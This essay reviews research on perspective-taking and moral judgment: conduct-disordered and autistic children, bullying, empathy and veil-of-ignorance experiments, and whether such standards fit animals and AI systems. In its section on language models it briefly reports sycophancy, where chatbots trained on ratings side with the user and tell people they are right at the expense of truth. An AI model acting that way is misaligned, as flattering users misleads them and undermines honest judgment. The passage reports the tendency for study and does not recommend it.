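| Understanding thoughts | 5 | 4 | 5 |
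| Understanding feelings | 4.5 | 3 | 5 |

The callous children behaved worst but understood the characters' thoughts about as well as the children without conduct disorder. This is good evidence that understanding what people think does not by itself stop a child from hurting them. The less callous children had more trouble with both kinds of question.

The evidence that callous children have a special difficulty with feelings is weaker. They scored only half a point below the children without conduct disorder on feelings, and Anastassiou-Hadjicharalambous and Warden did not test whether this gap was larger than the gap for thoughts. Verbal ability probably does not explain the results, because the three groups did about equally well at defining words. But the researchers did not measure memory or reasoning, and a child needs both to follow what Louise thinks Mary has bought.

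Poor perspective-taking may help lead the less callous children into trouble. In 1973 the psychologist Michael Chandler had delinquent boys make short films about people their own age, with each boy taking a turn at every role. The boys became better at role-taking and committed fewer recorded offences over the next year and a half. Jones and colleagues warn that teaching callous boys to recognise emotions could have the opposite effect, by making them better at manipulating their victims.

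Bullying often requires understanding other people. A child who leads a group against a classmate has to know which insult will hurt and who will join in. In 1999 Jon Sutton, Peter Smith and John Swettenham tested this idea against the common view that bullies are socially clumsy. They asked children about the thoughts and feelings of characters in stories, and the ringleaders scored higher overall than their followers, their victims and the children who stood up for the victims.

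Anastassiou-Hadjicharalambous and Warden report that when the researchers in this study separated questions about feelings from questions about thoughts, the ringleaders did better than their followers on feelings, and the groups did not differ on thoughts. People often cite the study as evidence that bullies are cold strategists, but this result suggests that a ringleader can see very well that someone is humiliated and carry on. The researchers tested the children only once, so they could not tell whether this skill helped them become ringleaders or came from practice in leading a group.

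Later findings conflict. *Theory of Mind and physical bullying in preschool children* reports that some studies found better theory of mind in bullies and others found worse, but that aggressive preschoolers consistently do worse. The kind of bullying may explain the difference, since a four-year-old can push someone over without understanding his mind, but a ten-year-old has to understand other children to turn a class against somebody. *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully-victims* raises another possibility, that only children who both bully and are bullied have poor theory of mind, because they lash out at threats rather than trying to gain status.

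### Caring without reading minds

Jones and colleagues looked for both patterns in one study. They compared 21 boys with psychopathic tendencies, 21 autistic boys, 23 boys who had conduct problems but were not especially callous, and 31 comparison boys, all aged 9 to 16. The boys imagined hurting someone their own age to get something they wanted, and rated how much they would care about the results. Boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than the comparison boys did about making the victim feel bad. The autistic boys' answers did not differ significantly from the comparison boys' answers.

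The autistic boys did worse on the theory-of-mind tasks, one of which was a story about a boy who hides some chocolate without knowing that a girl is watching him through the window. But nearly all the boys got nearly everything right, and the autistic boys scored less than one point below the other groups. They averaged 13.2 out of 14, while the comparison boys averaged 13.9 and the boys with psychopathic tendencies averaged 14.

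In a harder task, the boys described cartoons in which two triangles move as though one were, for example, tricking the other. The descriptions were scored for how much they explained the movements in terms of intentions. Autistic boys averaged 11.2, boys with psychopathic tendencies 12.3, and comparison boys 13.8. The boys with psychopathic tendencies did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, but with so few boys, this is weak evidence that their understanding was intact.

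*The relationship between psychopathy and autism* reports the same pattern in milder form in a study of 110 adults. Psychopathic traits were associated with less sharing of others' feelings but not with poorer cognitive perspective-taking, while autistic traits were associated with poorer perspective-taking but not with less sharing of feelings. The results for the autistic boys in Jones and colleagues' study therefore suggest that people can care about others even when they have difficulty working out what others think, not that people can be moral without empathic concern.

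### How autistic children judge right and wrong

In 1996 Blair tested two groups of autistic children, one that passed false-belief tasks and one that failed them. Both groups distinguished moral rules from conventional ones, as did children without autism.

In 2006 Alan Leslie and colleagues tested whether autistic children who failed false-belief tasks were merely reacting to signs of distress when they judged an act to be wrong. They added a story in which a child cries about something that isn't wrong. The autistic children did not treat the crying as proof of a moral offence. They could therefore tell an upset child from a wronged one, which seems to take some understanding of the situation.

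These are good counterexamples to the view that moral judgment requires understanding false beliefs. They are weaker evidence about moral maturity, because most three-year-olds also fail false-belief tasks, and nobody considers them morally mature. The children in these examples may also have been capable of a kind of perspective-taking that the tasks did not measure, such as recognising that a victim is in pain.

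Accidents are harder to judge, because intentions matter. In a 2005 study by Cathy Grant and colleagues, autistic children were as likely as other children to blame bad motives more than good ones. But when the researchers asked for reasons, most of the autistic children's explanations repeated the story. A test that scores reasons, as Kohlberg's did, could therefore place such a child at a low stage because he has trouble explaining himself.

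*Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* found a larger difference with a pair of stories like Piaget's. Margherita plays with scissors while her mother is out and cuts a little hole in her dress. Lucia wants to make paper flowers as a present for her mother and cuts a big hole in hers. Thirty autistic boys and 30 others said which girl was naughtier and why. They also answered a difficult belief question about where one character thinks another will go to buy ice cream.

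| | Judged by intention | Judged by the damage or the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic, passed the belief question | 11 | 4 |
| Non-autistic, failed it | 7 | 8 |
| Autistic, passed it | 2 | 3 |
| Autistic, failed it | 4 | 21 |

The study concludes that autistic children tend to have the less mature morality that Piaget found in young children, probably because of their difficulties with theory of mind. The table only partly supports this. Among the boys who failed the belief question, 47% of the non-autistic boys judged by intention, compared with 16% of the autistic boys. That difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), but if it is real, something besides the ability to answer belief questions must explain it. Eleven boys failed the question but still judged by intention, which they could do because the stories state what each girl wanted, so the boys didn't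 have to infer it.

The researchers also scored a reasonable answer as immature. Some boys said that both girls were naughty because both had used scissors without an adult. The researchers did not measure the non-autistic boys' IQ or verbal ability, which they assumed to be normal, while the autistic boys had an average IQ of 88.

Like the offenders who ignored the figure in the room, people who can pass a theory-of-mind test may not use that ability when they judge others. In 2011 Joseph Moran and colleagues studied autistic adults who did as well as other adults on such a test. When judging someone who had caused harm by accident, the autistic adults gave less weight than the others to the person's innocent intention and more to the result.

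### Kennett's argument from autism

Many philosophers, following David Hume, have thought that morality depends on empathy. Psychopaths seem to be evidence for this view, since they lack empathy and treat people badly. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that if a lack of empathy made people amoral, autistic people would be amoral too. Many of them find it very hard to imagine what others think or feel, but they are conscientious and want to do the right thing.

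Kennett thought these people reach their moral views by reasoning. A man who can't sense that his remark has hurt a colleague may still believe that other people's interests count as much as his own. If the colleague tells him so, he takes this as a reason to apologise, and he looks for a rule that will help him next time. Kennett, like Kant, saw this concern to act on good reasons as the core of moral agency. She thought psychopaths lack it, and pointed out that they often fail to act even on reasons that concern their own future.

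If Kennett is right, perspective-taking is a useful source of information, but people can get the same information by asking. The man in the example can give weight to his colleague's feelings without imagining them, but somebody has to thim about them, and he will miss many wrongs that nobody mentions. He may therefore judge particular cases worse than other people do, even if his principles are as good as theirs.

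Victoria McGeer accepted that many autistic people are moral agents but doubted that reason alone moves them. She suggested that the strong desire for order many of them describe can grow into a passion for rules that treat everyone consistently. In her view, moral agency always depends on feeling, but not necessarily feeling for other people. Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith asked whether some autistic people follow moral rules simply because they are rules. Blair's results are evidence against this as a general explanation, since the autistic children he tested did not treat all rules alike.

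A more basic problem is that Kennett's argument depends on autistic people lacking empathy, but the autistic boys whom Jones and colleagues studied reported as much concern for victims as other boys did. If autistic people generally care about others' suffering once they know about it, a follower of Hume can say that this concern makes them moral. Kennett's argument still counts against the claim that morality requires skill at imagining other minds, which is the claim that matters most for a test of perspective-taking.

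### The double empathy problem

Kennett and her critics mostly assumed that autistic people have a deficit in understanding others. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other because they experience the world differently. He called this the double empathy problem. Because non-autistic people are the majority and write the tests, their failures to understand autistic people rarely appear in the results.

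This objection is stronger against some tests than others. A false-belief task has a right answer no matter who wrote it, because a girl who did not see the chocolate move does not know where it is. The cartoon triangles have no thoughts, so the scorers can only compare a boy's description with the one the designers had in mind. Jones and colleagues scored how much the boys talked about intentions and, separately, how well their descriptions fitted the intended story. The autistic boys scored lower than the comparison boys only on the first score, so they may have understood the cartoons about as well but described them differently.

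Researchers have tested Milton's idea by having people pass a story along a chain. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues reported that chains of autistic people preserved the details as well as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more, as one would expect from a mismatch between groups. But in a much larger 2025 study of 311 people, all three kinds of chain did equally well. The new result counts against the idea that autistic people are poor communicators, but it doesn't support the idea that mixed pairs communicate worse. Retelling a story is much simpler than working out why someone is offended, so a fair test of Milton's claim would have autistic and non-autistic people judge one another's real quarrels.

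## Experiments in which adults are told to take another's viewpoint

People who often consider others' viewpoints may behave more fairly simply because they are more patient or more intelligent. An experimenter can rule out such explanations by telling a randomly chosen group of participants to take another person's perspective. If that group behaves differently from the rest, the instruction very probably caused the difference.

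Being told to take another's perspective is different from having the capacity or the disposition to do it. Nearly every adult in these experiments has the capacity. Disposition is how readily someone uses it without being asked. If a friend had told Ines that morning to picture Daniel's route to the hall, she might have left the note somewhere better without becoming a more considerate housemate in general.

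These experiments can test whether prompting adults to do more perspective-taking makes them fairer. They cannot show that perspective-taking is necessary for moral maturity, because participants who receive no instruction are also capable of it and may be doing it.

### Imagining her feelings or imagining your own

In 1997 the American psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues played undergraduates an invented radio interview with a young woman in serious need. They told a third of the students to stay objective, a third to imagine how the woman felt, and a third to imagine how they themselves would feel in her situation. Both kinds of imagining produced empathic concern, but the students who imagined themselves in her situation also felt personal distress.

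The distress matters because a distressed listener can feel better by turning off the radio, while a listener concerned for the woman wants her situation to improve. Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that this concern produces a desire to help others for their own sake. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), published by the National Humanities Center, he writes that 35 years of laboratory experiments support it quite strongly.

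The Golden Rule asks people to consider what they would want in another person's place. Batson, Lishner and colleagues tested whether this makes people act more fairly in *As you would have them do unto you* (2003). In the first experiment, each participant split two tasks between themselves and another participant. One task could earn raffle tickets, and the other was dull and earned nothing. Imagining themselves in the other person's place did little to make participants' decisions fairer.

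In the second experiment, participants would earn two raffle tickets for each correct answer and the other person would earn none. Participants could change this so that each person earned one. Those who first imagined themselves in the other person's place were more likely to make this change.

Participants may have learned something useful from imagining the other person's place only in the second experiment. In the first, they would have learned that the other person also wanted the better task, which they already knew. Someone about to earn two tickets, however, may not have thought about what it is like to earn none. But the second experiment also offered an equal split, whereas in the first somebody had to get the dull task, so the results do not show which difference mattered.

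Kohlberg could say that the participants in the first experiment completed only part of his procedure, which also requires people to ask which claims they could still uphold without knowing which person they were. Neither participant could uphold "I get the raffle tickets because I am the one deciding", but both could accept tossing a coin. The experiment shows that picturing oneself in another's place does not reliably lead people to take this second step.

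Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, contrasts the Golden Rule with the advice of the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, who urged people to take the concern they feel for those close to them and extend it to people further away. Someone following Mengzi might ask how he would assign the tasks if the other participant were his sister, so he would not have to begin with what he wants for himself.

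### Helping one child at the expense of others

Imagining someone's feelings produces concern with less distress, but it made people less just in two experiments that Batson reported in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995).

In one experiment, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for help from a charity. Some were told to listen objectively and others to imagine her feelings. They could then move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children with a stronger claim to it. About a third of those who had listened objectively moved her up, compared with about three quarters of those who had imagined her feelings.

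The participants who favoured one person agreed with the others that doing so was less fair and less moral than treating everyone alike. The instruction had made them want to help Sheri so much that they acted against their own view of fairness, so a test of moral judgment alone could have missed the change.

A defender of role reversal can reply that these participants considered only one position. If they had also imagined being a sicker child further up the list, they might have left Sheri where she was. This is a good reply, but it sets a standard that is harder to meet, because in real life people often hear from one person and know the others only as names or numbers. It also creates a problem for test designers, because a respondent who describes one character's suffering insightfully may score well and still be unfair to the other characters.

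### Expecting the worst of other people

In *When perspective taking increases taking*, Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) asked participants to divide a scarce resource among several parties. According to the Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, they asked half the participants how much it would be fair for them to take, and asked the other half to think about what would be fair for the others and then write down a fair amount for each party.

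People who had considered the others said that a smaller share was fair for themselves, but they took more of the resource when they had the chance.

Epley and colleagues use the term reactive egoism for cases where considering other people's viewpoints leads someone to act more selfishly, because she expects them to be selfish. Suppose four farmers share a well that can supply 100 buckets a day. A farmer who thinks about her neighbours may see that a fair share is 25 buckets each. She may also suspect that each of the other three plans to take 33, which would leave her with one. If she then takes 40 before they arrive, she behaves worse than before even though she has a better idea of what is fair. The effect was weaker in cooperative situations.

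The suspicion that comes from taking an opponent's perspective may also be wrong. Eyal, Steffel and Epley review these experiments in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018) and report that people who took an opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be, so they were defending themselves against more selfishness than they faced. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (2006), suggest that considering other people's perspectives can bring to mind cynical theories about how people behave, particularly in competition.

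Considering others can cause resentment even when they are not rivals. People in groups often overestimate their own share of the work, and thinking about what the others did corrects the error. But Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) found in four further experiments that people who had contributed a lot were less satisfied and less interested in working with the group again after they had considered the others' contributions. Someone who has done most of the washing-up may feel worse after recalling what each housemate did. She may be right to feel that way, so her resentment is not clearly a moral failure.

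In *From Glue to Gasoline*, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found that taking another's perspective in competitive situations led people to use underhand negotiating tactics and to deceive a partner.

They also tested cheating with anagrams, in an experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *The Dark Side of Empathy*. Participants recalled someone they had competed or cooperated with, and some took that person's perspective. All participants then reported how many of four anagrams they had solved. Two had no solution, so anyone who claimed more than two was wrong and probably lying. Among participants who took the other person's perspective, those who recalled a competitor were more likely to exaggerate than those who recalled a cooperator.

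Pierce and colleagues think competitors behave unethically to avoid being exploited. This explains the negotiations better than the anagrams, because a remembered rival could not exploit anyone through an anagram test. Perhaps recalling the rival's point of view put people in a competitive mood that lasted into the next task.

The results show that perspective-taking is not sufficient for good conduct, and that its effects depend on what people are trying to find out. The farmer at the well asked herself what her neighbours would do, but Kohlberg wanted her to ask what she could accept if she were one of them. The results are not a reason to avoid thinking about opponents, since Eyal and colleagues cite other negotiation studies in which perspective-taking improved the outcome for both sides.

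### Guessing what someone thinks, or asking

Even a person with good intentions needs to understand others accurately. Eyal and colleagues asked 336 people to predict whether telling people to put themselves in another person's shoes would improve their performance on various tests of understanding others. About 68% thought it would. The researchers then ran 25 experiments and found no consistent evidence that it did.

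In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers, for example by naming the emotion in a photograph of a face or trying to tell real smiles from fake ones. The analysis compared 1,103 people, some of whom were told to take the other person's viewpoint and some of whom were given no instruction. The instructed group took longer but did slightly worse, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between people. This difference was not reliable from one experiment to the next, so the safest conclusion is that the instruction didn't help.

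A photograph of a stranger may give people too little information. The 825 people in the next nine experiments had more. Most of them predicted the tastes or opinions of a romantic partner, or of a stranger they had just talked to. Telling people to take the other person's viewpoint made them slightly less accurate or made no difference, depending on how the researchers measured accuracy.

The instruction did reduce egocentrism. In a false-belief task like the one about Sally's ball, but with a violin, participants given the instruction thought it less likely that the owner would look where the violin really was. Knowing where it was could only mislead them in this task, but in ordinary life one's own view is often a good guide to someone else's. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better by assuming that their spouses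 agreed with them about everything.

The final experiment compared imagining a partner's viewpoint with asking about it. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how much the other would agree with 20 statements, such as that police should use whatever force is necessary to maintain law and order. Some predictors used any strategy they liked. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, then predicted the exact answers on a seven-point scale.

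| | Any strategy | Imagined the partner's day | Asked about half the statements (two groups) | Asked about all the statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in points on the scale | 1.46 | 1.71 | 1.15 and 1.21 | 0.88 |
| Predictions exactly right, out of 20 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Predictions they thought were exactly right | 12.6 | 13.5 | 14.5 and 13.5 | 14.8 |

Those who imagined their partner's day made larger errors than those who could use any strategy, though the difference in the number of exactly right answers could be due to chance. Everyone was far too confident, and those who had imagined the day believed they had got more than three times as many answers right as they had.

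Asking people for their opinions would be expected to help one predict those opinions, and the people who discussed half the statements improved only on that half. Writing about a partner's day has little obvious connection to a question about the police, so a more relevant exercise might have worked better.

The comparison group was probably also considering the other person's perspective. In eight of the first 15 experiments, participants rated on a seven-point scale how hard they had tried to adopt that perspective. The averages were between 4.1 and 5.4 without the instruction and between 5.4 and 5.9 with it. Eyal and colleagues therefore tested the effect of extra effort by people who were already trying. A person who never considers anyone else might benefit much more.

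Their results support Young's advice to ask and listen instead of relying on imagination. They also give further reason to doubt interviews about fictional characters, whom respondents cannot ask. But the experiments tested perspective-taking only as a way to find things out. After Daniel has told Ines exactly what he thinks, she still has to decide whether she could accept her own excuse if she were in his position.

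### Reasoning from behind a veil of ignorance

An experiment can give people the facts about everyone's position and ask them to reason as if they could be any of the people involved. This is closer to Kohlberg's exchange of roles and to Rawls's original position. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) tested the method in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants.

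One of the dilemmas is a version of the trolley problem in which the only way to save five people is to push a sixth off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six. After learning their odds of surviving under each choice, they said what they would selfishly want the decision-maker to do. They then judged the ordinary version, which didn't ask them to imagine being one of the six. The other participants judged only the ordinary version.

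The exercise made people more likely to approve of pushing. Huang and colleagues call this the utilitarian choice, because it has the best total result. They found similar effects in a medical dilemma, in one about self-driving cars and in a real decision about a donation. In the donation decision, as Marketplace explains in *Want to be fair?* (2020), participants chose whether to give $200 to a charity that could cure two people in India of blindness or to one that could cure one American. Those who had done the veil exercise, imagining a two in three chance of being one of the Indians, were more likely to choose the Indian charity.

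These effects might have come from thinking about probabilities or the people involved, rather than from impartiality. Huang and colleagues tested this with 735 participants and a scenario in which a self-driving car can either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. One group imagined a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian. The other imagined a nine in ten chance of being the passenger, which takes the same arithmetic but is not impartial. The first group then gave more utilitarian answers than the second.

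However, the second exercise encouraged people to side with the passenger, which could have created part of the difference by making their later answers less utilitarian. Huang and colleagues report that further experiments ruled out anchoring, the tendency to stay close to one's first answer, as an explanation of their findings.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, an overlapping team applied the exercise to a decision that hospitals feared they would face. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) described a doctor with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrives first, and a 25-year-old moments later. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80.

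Participants behind the veil imagined having an even chance of being either patient. Their average gain would be 7.5 years (half of 15) if the doctor treated the older patient and 27.5 years (half of 55) if he treated the younger one. In the first study, which analysed 414 people, 66% of those who had done the exercise later judged it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53% of those who had not.

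The team then repeated the study exactly. Among the 1,256 people analyzed, the figures were 61% and 53%. More people in the veil group had been excluded for failing the comprehension questions, which could have biased the result, but the effect remained when the researchers included everyone. The replication succeeded, although the same team ran it and recruited participants through the same website.

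The second study was large enough to compare age groups. The table gives the percentage who thought it acceptable to treat the younger patient.

| Participant's age | No exercise | After the veil exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the exercise eliminated self-serving bias among older people. The results fit this, though only 37 people aged 60 or over did the exercise and passed the comprehension questions. Older participants may also have sincerely believed in "first come, first served", in which case the exercise changed their principle instead of removing a bias. If young people were biased towards the young patient, the exercise should have affected them too, but their support for that patient fell by only four percentage points, which could be chance.

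These are the most encouraging results for Kohlberg's idea, because a short, structured exercise in taking others' positions changed people's later moral judgments. In the ventilator study, it also brought the judgments of younger and older participants closer together. But participants answered right after the exercise, so the results do not show that it gave anyone a lasting disposition to reason this way. Most of the dilemmas also do not test whether people would act on their new judgments when doing so went against their own interests.

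### Whether the veil made people's judgments better

Calling the change an improvement requires a view about which answers are right. In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that people should judge actions by their results. But the exercise told participants to be selfish and gave them an equal chance of being each person. Anyone who follows those instructions and wants the best odds will choose the option that saves the most people. The experiments show that this reasoning carries over to the ordinary dilemma, but a critic of consequentialism can accept that finding and still doubt that the reasoning should affect people's answers there.

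*'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* found that people who were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several were not more impartial about matters such as giving up something of their own to help distant strangers. The participants had done no perspective-taking exercise, so the finding does not refute Huang and colleagues' explanation. But it does mean that willingness to sacrifice one person to save several cannot be used as a measure of impartiality.

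Another possible explanation is that the exercise just makes people notice everyone in the story. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, connect veil-of-ignorance reasoning with perspective-taking accessibility, or how readily a person can consider the different viewpoints in a dilemma. To separate this effect from impartiality, an experimenter could have people describe all six positions in the footbridge dilemma without imagining that they might occupy any of them.

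People behind a veil of ignorance sometimes favour helping the worst-off over producing the largest total. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* reports five studies, which recruited 2,508 people, about an AI assistant that would help a group whose members had started in unequal positions. Participants chose whether the assistant should maximise the group's total or give priority to the worst-off. Those who did not know their own position chose priority for the worst-off more often than those who knew it.

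This is closer to what Rawls expected, while the footbridge results are closer to what Harsanyi expected. The tasks differ in many ways. In the footbridge task, nobody can be helped just a little, and the exercise states everyone's odds of survival. An experimenter who tells people to assume equal odds has already adopted much of Harsanyi's version of the veil.

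## Whether the standard can apply to minds that did not grow up as humans

The older people in the ventilator study had a personal stake to set aside. A language model can go through the same veil-of-ignorance exercise, but it has no age and will never need a ventilator, so it may reach an impartial verdict without having to set aside a stake of its own.

Psychologists wrote their tests of moral development for people, so they could leave several assumptions unstated. They could assume that the person taking the test starts with her own viewpoint and has to overcome it to see anyone else's, and that she grew up gradually, with each way of reasoning building on an earlier one. They could also assume that things can go well or badly for her, so she knows from experience what other people stand to lose. Finally, they could assume that she has not learned the answers from the test itself and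 that her judgment has some influence on what she wants to do.

These assumptions sometimes fail in people too. A psychology student may have already read about the Heinz dilemma, and a psychopathic offender may know that something is wrong and not care. But the assumptions hold for most people, which is partly why a psychologist can learn from a child's answer.

### Apes and monkeys

Other animals meet most of these conditions. A chimpanzee has a point of view, a long childhood and much to lose, and it can't have learned the answer to the Sally-Anne false-belief test by reading about it.

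In 2000 Brian Hare and colleagues let a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one. One piece of food lay in the open, and another behind a barrier where only the low-ranking animal could see it. The low-ranking chimpanzees went for the hidden piece more often, which suggests that they can work out what another animal sees. However, they might just have learned to avoid food that a dominant animal is facing.

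In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tried to rule out explanations of this kind. They let some apes discover that a screen was opaque, and others that they could see through an identical-looking one. All the apes then watched a film in which a man stood behind such a screen while someone moved an object he wanted. The apes that had experienced the screen as opaque tended to look where the man would wrongly expect the object to be. Since both groups saw the same film, a rule about the man's visible behaviour can't easily explain the difference between them. The apes seem to have used their own experience to predict what he would believe.

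There is also some evidence of moral motivation in animals. In 1964 Jules Masserman and colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a chain that delivered food when pulled but also shocked another monkey. Most went hungry rather than keep pulling it, and one did not pull it for twelve days. The philosopher Mark Rowlands argued in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that such animals may be moral subjects, meaning that they sometimes act for moral reasons, such as another's suffering. He distinguished moral subjects from moral agents, who can examine their reasons and are responsible for what they do.

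A sceptic can say that the monkeys only wanted to end their own discomfort at the other's distress, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. But if Rowlands is right, an animal can have a moral motive and still score nothing on Kohlberg's interview, because it cannot give reasons. Language models can give reasons at any length, but most of the other conditions are in doubt for them.

### Whose viewpoint a language model has to overcome

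A language model can fail a false-belief task the same way a three-year-old does, because the story it receives includes facts that Sally doesn't know. In that limited sense, a model has a viewpoint to overcome.

A chatbot doesn't own a bicycle, so it has no self-interested reason to favour either Ines or Daniel. Yet it may favour whichever of them is typing, because its developers trained it on people's ratings and people like to hear that they are right. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes this tendency, called sycophancy, as producing answers that appeal to human evaluators at the expense of the truth. Kohlberg was looking for people who could not leave their own position, but someone testing a chatbot also has to check whether it adopts the user's position too readily.

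A model's answers may also express its developer's viewpoint. *Governing AI through character* examines what the AI company Anthropic has published about its model Claude. Anthropic allows the model some kinds of disagreement, such as refusing a harmful request, and classes others as misalignment. The paper argues that the company has already made many of the moral judgments by choosing the principles, labels and thresholds. Children also get their first moral views from others, but a child can argue with a friend about whether the marble was out, and the friend may give way. Training by ratings is closer to the adult orders Piaget described, because the model can't dispute a rating.

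### Goertzel and Bugaj's stages for artificial minds

Some AI researchers have proposed raising a machine through moral stages. Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj did so in "Stages of Ethical Development in Artificial General Intelligence Systems", a workshop paper for AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means an AI system that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can.

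Goertzel and Bugaj took their levels of thinking from Piaget and added a "reflexive" one, at which a mind can examine and revise its own way of thinking. They combined Kohlberg's account of justice with Gilligan's account of care. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) sets out the resulting four stages, which the table summarises.

| Stage | Level of thinking | Consideration of others |
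|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Infantile to early concrete | Some empathy, but no consistent regard for others' rights, intentions or feelings |
| Conventional | Concrete | A limited theory of mind, a grasp of the Golden Rule, and empathy mainly for those who are similar |
| Mature | Formal | Reason extends empathy and theory of mind to unfamiliar people, and decides when to act on empathy |
| Enlightened | Reflexive | Compassion for all sentient beings, and a willingness to revise even the deepest beliefs |

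On this theory, a system needs both justice and care to reach the mature stage. Participants in Batson's experiment favoured Sheri Summers unfairly after imagining her feelings, which shows why this requirement is sensible. A mature agent in Goertzel and Bugaj's sense would have used reason to limit the effect of that empathy.

Goertzel and Pitt also describe how one might teach such a system. In their OpenCog project, they planned to have human players teach game characters by rewarding or reproaching them and explaining why. They say teachers should visibly follow their own principles. Teachers should also leave abstract lessons about justice until the system has learned to share with its peers, because before then it could not connect those lessons with anything it had experienced.

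Under the plan, OpenCog's goals would at first incline it to seek the teacher's approval. Piaget might have objected that a system with that goal can succeed by learning what pleases the teacher. Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, objects more generally to teaching machines rules like the Golden Rule, which a single reasoner applies alone. Cox prefers a dialogical approach, for much the same reason that Habermas preferred real discussion to Rawls's veil of ignorance.

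Goertzel and Pitt themselves doubt that a machine could follow the human path very closely. They trace human empathy to an infant's physical contact with its parents and to people's ability to synchronise their breathing with those around them. A system with a metal body, or one that only exchanges text, has no such history. They therefore recommend giving it explicit goals rather than imitating human motivation. This is a reasonable precaution, but it breaks the connection between mature reasoning and mature motives that made the stages interesting. A machine whose motives come from somewhere else could reason like a mature person without wanting what a mature person wants. The theory also lacks an experiment in which an AI system passed through the stages in order.

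Today's language models did not grow up in this way. Their training text mixes playground rules with Kant, and developers don't wait for a model to learn the simpler rules before training it on Kant. One might reply that a mind's history is irrelevant. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend a related principle about moral status, meaning how much a being's interests count for their own sake. They argue that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of how they came into existence.

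Something similar is plausible for moral maturity. If a machine really did give everyone's claims their due, it would be odd to call it immature because it had never played marbles. But history still matters as evidence. When a sixteen-year-old defends Heinz by appealing to the value of life, people who have watched her argue with her brothers for ten years have some idea of the thinking behind her answer. A tester who gets the same answer from a model has no such history to draw on and has to find other evidence.

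### Moral agents without minds

People who imagine being Heinz's wife, who could lose her life, or the druggist, who could lose his property, draw on their own experience of wanting and losing things. It is unclear whether any AI system has such experience, and philosophers disagree about whether a moral agent needs it.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that a program can be a moral agent. They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it acts. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine a human and a program treating patients in a hospital. One kills a patient and the other cures one. Both acted on the information they had, and both could have acted differently. Floridi and Sanders think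 that if you cannot tell from this description which is the human, you should accept both as moral agents.

They can call software accountable without blaming it, because they separate accountability, which means being the source of a good or bad action, from responsibility, which involves having intentions and deserving praise or blame. A hospital can correct or disconnect a program that harms patients without asking whether it feels guilty, much as people retrain a dangerous dog.

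Carissa Véliz rejects this view in *Moral Zombies* (2021). In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz compares algorithms to zombies that behave as moral agents do. She argues that an agent needs to have felt pain to understand what it means to hurt someone. In her view, a "value" in an algorithm that feels nothing can only be an item on a list with a number for its importance. She argues that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons.

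The two sides disagree partly about what the term "moral agent" is for. Floridi and Sanders want to identify everything that can do moral harm, so that someone can put the harm right. Véliz wants to know what can understand the harm and answer for it. A hospital needs to identify sources of such harm whether or not they can understand it and answer for it.

Véliz's claim about understanding is harder to assess. People born unable to feel physical pain can still learn that it is wrong to burn somebody. Véliz could answer that they have suffered in other ways, from grief or fear, and can reason from those experiences. Kennett's argument from autism counts somewhat against Véliz's claim, because it suggests that a person may treat others' suffering as a reason to act without being able to imagine it. But the people Kennett discusses have feelings and interests of their own, so her argument does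 not extend to a machine that has none.

No question-and-answer test of perspective-taking can settle the dispute, because a zombie would by definition give the same answers as a feeling person. If Véliz is right, even a perfect score would not show moral understanding. It could still show that a system takes everyone's situation into account, which a patient or a judge might reasonably care about.

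Role reversal needs some rewording for an agent without interests. Kohlberg wanted the druggist to consider what *he* could accept if he were the dying woman. If nothing is good or bad for the machine, the question of what it could accept may have no answer. It can still work out which claims a person could uphold in each position, the step in Kohlberg's procedure that sorts good claims from bad ones. The veil exercise is harder to adapt because Huang and colleagues told their participants to choose selfishly, and a machine without self-interest could only predict what a selfish person would choose.

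### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

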